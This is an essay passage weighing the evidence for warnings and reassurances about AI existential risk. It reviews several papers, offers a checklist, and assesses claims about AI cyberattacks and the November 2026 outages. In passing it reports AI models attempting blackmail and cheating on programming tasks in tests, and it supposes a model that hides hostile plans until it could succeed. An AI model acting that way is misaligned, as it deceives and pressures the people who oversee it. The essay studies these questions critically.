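In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology review papers on AI and existential risk. They found 233 papers in two large databases of academic journals and kept 81 after removing duplicates and those that weren't mainly about the subject. From the faults they saw in these papers, they derived a "heuristic", a list of more than a dozen questions to ask about any claim about AI and existential risk.

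Three questions are useful for telling a well-founded warning from an inflated one. Does the author explain how today's AI would become a superintelligence? What would count as proof that people had lost control? Does the author mention chips, electricity, owners and laws, or assume that AI grows by itself? Almost none of the 81 papers discussed these conditions.

Other questions would have misled people in the past. One is whether the author argues mainly from theory or models, which the review treats as a bad sign. Leo Szilard had only theory when he began to worry about a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before anyone had found an element that could sustain one. The chemists who warned about CFCs in 1974 relied on laboratory chemistry and calculation, years before anyone measured the damage over Antarctica. Both warnings were sound. Bareis and colleagues didn't try their questions on old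 warnings whose outcome is known, the natural way to find out whether the questions work, and they don't explain how to combine the answers.

Bareis and colleagues particularly distrust probabilities, because numbers give a guess an "aura of perceived objectivity". This is a fair complaint about an estimate as precise as 7.3%. But they also hold that nobody can prove or disprove these futures, only judge how plausible they are, and then conclude that they are "wishful-worries" rather than plausible developments that policy makers must prioritize. Anyone who judges a danger not plausible enough to prioritize is using a threshold, even if it is unstated. A figure like "2%" gives readers who disagree a clearer claim to argue against than "not plausible enough" does.

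The review also covers only the arguments in its 81 papers. It acknowledges that the two databases miss some scientific views and that much of the debate takes place in books and blogs. A claim can still be true even if the papers supporting it are bad.

### Threats with charisma

The sociologist Max Weber used "charisma" for the quality that makes people treat a leader as if he had superhuman powers. Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, apply the word to dangers. They compare these dangers to endangered species, where the public cares a great deal about the Siberian tiger and very little about the sandy blind mole-rat. By this comparison, Skynet gets far more attention than climate change.

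Agar and Vilaça distinguish two kinds of cause for a change in worry. An intrinsic cause is new evidence about the danger, and an extrinsic cause is anything else. For example, a viewer who starts to fear fungi after watching *The Last of Us*, a television series about a fungal pandemic that threatens to wipe out humanity, has an extrinsic cause. Scientific evidence of such infections in mice would be an intrinsic cause. Agar and Vilaça accept that ChatGPT's abilities were an intrinsic cause for worrying a bit more about superintelligence, but they suspect that films account for some of the increase in worry.

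The distinction helps a person examine her own fear, since she can ask what she has learned since she was last calm, but it can't show that she is too afraid. Agar and Vilaça say they don't estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is, yet they conclude that people tend to worry about it too much. If someone worried too little before seeing a film, the film may bring her closer to the right level. They accept this for climate change, where they think *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) did some good by making the subject more exciting, even though climate scientists don't take its abrupt ice age seriously. Whether *The Terminator* did good or harm depends on the size of the risk from AI, which they don't estimate.

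They also argue that people have a "finite pool of worry", a phrase from the psychologist Elke Weber, so worrying about Skynet leaves less worry for climate change. The evidence is mixed. In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign that the pandemic had reduced their concern about the climate. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a 2025 review, cites other studies in which climate worry fell during the pandemic or during wars. For AI, the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi found no such trade-off.

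One of Agar and Vilaça's reassurances is weak. They point out that the launch codes for American nuclear weapons are very unlikely to appear in the text that language models learn from, but a model that can break into a computer network doesn't need to have read the password beforehand.

Their remedy is "imagination insurance". Before deciding how much to worry about each threat, humanity should collect as many possible causes of extinction as it can, including from people whose imaginations Hollywood hasn't shaped. This could help prevent missed alarms, and it requires few resources. Someone would still have to estimate how likely each cause is.

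### The demand for a falsifiable warning

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule something out, so that an observation could show it to be false. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares's book fails this test. They ask for predictions about today's systems, and agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for evidence of an existing hostile superintelligence. They call a theory of how AI training works "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts nothing until a superintelligence arrives.

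The main difficulty with this demand is that nobody can test a warning of extinction by waiting, because if the warning is right, the people waiting will die. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that people can test safety measures only on AI too weak to kill everyone, and that the measures must then work the first time on AI strong enough to do so.

Waiting to see what happens is an even worse way to test reassurances than warnings. If somebody built a superintelligence with today's methods and people survived, the survivors could say that Yudkowsky and Soares had been wrong. But the claim that no superintelligence will ever kill everyone could be refuted only by human extinction, and nobody would be left to recognize the error.

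It is still reasonable to ask for tests of the separate steps. Physicists couldn't safely try setting fire to the atmosphere, but they could measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. With AI, one such step is the claim that training produces goals nobody intended. As evidence, Yudkowsky and Soares cite six kinds of misbehavior, including blackmail in tests and cheating on programming tasks. They also hold that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence of good goals, because companies train it to be friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that by this reasoning, a coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison everyone.

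It can be consistent to learn a lot from bad behavior and little from good behavior, but only within limits. Suppose someone gives the theory a 50% chance of being true and expects a 10% chance that a certain model will attempt blackmail in a test. If blackmail would raise her estimate to 80%, then no blackmail has to lower it to 46.7%, because the two results must average out to the 50% she started from:

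0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 46.7% = 50%

A single test without blackmail lowers the estimated risk only slightly, but many independent ones would lower it a lot. Someone who raises their estimate after each bad result but never lowers it after a good one is making a mistake.

Barnett and colleagues make a stronger point about the six examples. Blackmail, flattery and antisemitism are all things humans do, so a model that learned from human writing might do them without having any alien goals. An observation that both theories predict equally well gives no reason to prefer either. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares, but it means that someone who is nearly certain they are right must get her certainty from somewhere else. (A very powerful machine with ordinary human vices would also be alarming.)

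Their own favorite observation is that people rarely, if ever, catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone. It has the same defect, because both sides should expect to see few such plots today. They write that the theory would most naturally predict these plots, but a machine with bad goals and good judgment would have little reason to plot while it was sure to fail.

Barnett and colleagues also doubt that a sharp line will separate AI too weak to be dangerous from AI too strong to stop. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. If AI spends years at a similar stage, people can watch for problems and correct them. Anyone who thinks this stage will be too short, or that the problems won't be visible during it, should say what they expect to see instead. This demand is more modest than falsifiability, and people can meet it in time.

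### A working list

Seven questions seem worth asking about any claim, whether it is alarming or reassuring.

One criterion is whether the person giving the warning can describe the steps from present AI to the harm. Someone who can't may only be expressing a mood. But some true warnings come without a mechanism. In 1847 the physician Ignaz Semmelweis showed that far fewer mothers died in a Vienna maternity ward once doctors disinfected their hands. He couldn't properly explain why, and many doctors rejected his advice. A detailed mechanism also isn't enough to make a warning well-founded. The grey goo scenario, in which self-replicating nanomachines consume the biosphere, had a detailed mechanism but has never happened.

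A well-founded warning includes an estimate of how likely the harm is and by when. Without a probability and a date, the claim that AI "could" do something can never be proved wrong. But precision is easy to fake. William Miller's followers named the exact day of Christ's return, and in *Terminator 2*, Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. Eastern time on August 29, 1997. A wide range supported by reasons is therefore better than an exact figure given without explanation.

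Asking someone what they would expect to see if they were wrong exposes beliefs that nothing could change. This test favors warnings about gradual dangers, because a sudden one may give no sign until it is too late. People may also look at the wrong evidence. Rising test scores, for example, show that AI is becoming more capable, but they are little evidence of its goals.

*Does the support come from more than one source?* Ten separate findings are much stronger evidence than one finding that ten newspapers repeat. But Lucy Deane was right about asbestos when few others were looking into it, and sources that seem independent can share a fault. If METR's measurements were wrong, for example, every forecaster who relies on them would be misled.

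*Has the speaker revised the estimate, and why?* People who follow the evidence usually have to change their estimates sometimes. But someone new to thinking about AI has no record of revisions, and someone whose first estimate was good may not need to change it much. People can also change their estimates often just to match their friends'.

*Has the speaker answered the best objections?* Critics who refute the plots of films have not answered the strongest arguments for concern about AI. Practiced debaters do well by this criterion whether or not they are right, but a nurse who notices that a drug is harming her patients may do badly.

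*Does the proposed response fit the risk?* According to *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026), the cluster of computer outages in November 2026 set off panic buying. Keeping a few days' food and some cash at home is cheap and sensible, but emptying the shops creates a shortage that the outages hadn't caused. A foolish response, such as the woman's decision to stop saving for her retirement because of a 5% risk, doesn't show that the estimate behind it is wrong.

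Giving each question one point and adding up the points would be a mistake, because a date and a modest proposal don't make a claim sound if it has no mechanism and no evidence. Even a warning that does well on all seven questions can turn out to be false, as a reasonable one about saccharin did.

### Tone, religious imagery and motives

The Karlsruhe questions also cover an author's tone and interests. These are weak criteria, because sound and unsound warnings don't differ much in either. People who think millions may die tend to sound frightened, whether or not they are right. False reassurance can sound calm. In January 1954, American tobacco companies published a polite "Frank Statement" in hundreds of newspapers, saying they believed their products didn't harm health.

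Religious imagery is no better a guide to whether a warning is inflated. *Big Bang, Low Bar* quotes a newspaper article in which critics say that warnings about AI "sound closer to a religion than research". Barnett and colleagues are more careful and call Yudkowsky and Soares's *method* theological, meaning that it consists of long chains of abstract reasoning, explained through parables, about a being nobody has observed. This criticism is serious because the evidence is missing, and calling the method theology adds only an insult.

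A speaker's motives matter when her word is all we have, but much less when she gives an argument that others can check. Barnett and colleagues have a stake of their own because they run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate human work. They show this stake in their opening sentence, where they write that critics think their work will destroy the world. Their argument about blackmail is still good.

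People also get motives wrong. Bareis and colleagues write that the close ties of the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen to Vice President JD Vance helped bring the existential risk agenda to the center of American policy. But Thiel has compared people who warn about superintelligence to the Antichrist.

### Four warnings and a reassurance

| | Machines will judge and punish humankind | AI will make serious cyberattacks cheap | Superintelligence will probably kill everyone by 2030 | AI caused the outages of November 2026 | There is no existential risk from AI |
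|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | None: no reason why a machine would care about guilt | Clear: a model finds and exploits weaknesses without a team of experts | Partial: a motive, but no convincing account of how it would kill everyone | Vague: self-repairing code overwhelms old systems | None: no account of what would keep a superintelligence safe |
| Probability and date | Neither, outside films | Usually neither, but easy to add | Both: over 50%, by 2030 | Date known, probability rarely given | Implies 0%, forever |
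| Signs that would change the estimate | None offered | Tests with active defenders, and real attacks | Some, but mostly about abilities | Technical reports on each outage | None offered |
| Independent support | Films that borrow from one another | Government tests and real break-ins | Some insiders, but no broad survey or tournament | An unnamed contact and some intuitions | Skeptical experts, who mostly give low figures rather than zero |
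| Revision | None needed in fiction | Testers build harder networks as models improve | Varies: some forecasters revise their dates openly | Little: believers distrust the explanations | Hard, since there is no estimate to revise |
| Best objections | Ignores the likelier case of an indifferent machine | Partly answered: defenders have AI too | Partly answered: factories, armies and time remain | Ignores the separate causes | Ignores them and discusses motives |
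| Response | Moral improvement, which wouldn't stop an indifferent machine | Better security, useful in any case | Drastic measures, which a true estimate would justify | Panic buying | No precautions at all |
| Result | Inflated | Well-founded, within limits | Inflated in probability and date | Unsupported, except for an indirect link | Inflated reassurance |

The fear that AI will judge humanity and condemn it, which Conway found in many films, is the least well founded of the four warnings. Nobody has given a reason to expect this, though its probability isn't quite zero, because models can pick up attitudes from the stories they are trained on, and some of those stories condemn humanity.

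The warning about cyberattacks meets these criteria best. The British AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, while an earlier model never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the computing cost of the quickest run at about $50.

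GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. This is a small sample, and a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a one in twenty chance of doing the same. But even 78% would be alarming. The more important limits are that the models' safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result is therefore better evidence that attacks are cheap against a network nobody is actively defending than that they are cheap against any network.

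Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Shermer mentions that hackers using AI tools broke into the European Commission's personnel systems in October. The best objection is that defenders can use AI to find and repair the same weaknesses, so cheaper attacks needn't mean more successful ones. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has told organizations to reassess their resilience now. This advice is proportionate because most of the precautions would also help against human hackers.

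The claim that superintelligence will more likely than not cause human extinction by 2030 is clear enough that we can work out what it requires. If there is an 80% chance that somebody builds a superintelligence by then, the superintelligence must have more than a 62.5% chance of killing everyone in the time left. If the chance of building one is only 50%, even certain death afterwards wouldn't make extinction by 2030 more likely than not. The evidence that a machine would have lasting bad goals and be able to defeat humanity is too thin to support such figures. Yudkowsky and Soares don't make this claim, since they give no date, and neither did Jacob Coxon, who gave no probability. A warning that gave a probability of a few percent by 2100 would be close to what several groups of forecasters have said.

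The rumor about the outages is harder to judge, because it comes in several versions. According to the Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), the outages began with Microsoft's email and office services on November 11, and within a week United Airlines, Apple and Marriott had trouble too. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused any of them.

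The strongest version of the rumor is that a superintelligence caused the incidents. Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, told Fox News "I believe that it's the SI", using the administration's term for AI. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* that Mullin's source was one contact in the technology industry, whom he wouldn't name. The contact theorized that programs that write and repair their own code might overwhelm systems that can't keep up. In the same interview, Mullin called the incidents "all individually unrelated".

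The known causes fit that second remark much better. The aviation authority said a flood of data had destabilized old equipment, which disrupted 17 of its 22 control centers. Microsoft blamed a bug from July, heavier traffic and reduced server capacity, and said AI agents weren't involved. Gary Marcus told Lichtenberg that he shared the contact's intuition and doubted the companies were being fully candid. He may be right about their candor, since companies are reluctant to explain their mistakes, but a poor explanation from Microsoft isn't evidence for a different one.

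A weaker version of the rumor has some support. AI has recently helped people find serious flaws in widely used software, and organizations are hurrying to repair them before hackers can exploit them, which can break things. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said this happened at the National Security Agency, where some systems didn't come back up after patching. So AI probably played an indirect part in at least one outage. Faulty code written by AI could also have caused some of the others, since we can't tell from an announcement of "a software bug" who or what wrote it.

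The record of past outages is a better reason to doubt the rumor than the identity of those who spread it. That week had more outages than any other in the previous twelve months, but similar numbers had occurred before then. *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages* (Sabin, 2026) reports that suspected bots wrote about 30% of the posts promoting conspiracy theories. But during one of the outages, at the software company Workday, they wrote 34% of such posts and 27% of all the others, so their share was only slightly higher among the conspiracy posts.

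The reassurance in the last column of the table does about as badly as the rumor. In the CSIS essay, James Lewis calls the existential threat from AI "nonsense with no basis in fact". He gives no probability and names nothing that would change his mind. His main argument is that the fear of AI is the latest in a series of panics, and that the earlier ones, such as the 1960s fears of famine, all proved wrong. Yet he accepts that nuclear war posed a real existential risk, so at least one technology has deserved such fears.

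Another of Lewis's examples weakens his argument. In 2019, a pundit predicted a pandemic that would quickly kill tens of millions. Lewis counts this as a false alarm because Covid-19 killed 7 million people in three years, but that figure includes only officially reported deaths. The World Health Organization estimates that there were nearly 15 million more deaths than normal in the first two years alone. Although the pundit overstated the toll, he predicted a deadly pandemic shortly before one began.

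Some people reassure themselves by appealing to ignorance. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, criticizes an argument by the economist Tyler Cowen, who wrote of life after major technological change that "No one can foresee those futures!" If so, no one can foresee that they will be safe either. Uncertainty is a good reason to reject risk estimates of both 0% and 99%, but not a reason to prefer the lower one.

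A better reassurance would be that AI has less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters in 2022 gave a median estimate of 0.38%. They stated a probability and a date, they had to defend their views against specialists who disagreed, and anyone can check their forecasts on questions that have since been answered. They underestimated progress in AI on those questions, which is a reason to raise their figure somewhat but not to ignore it.
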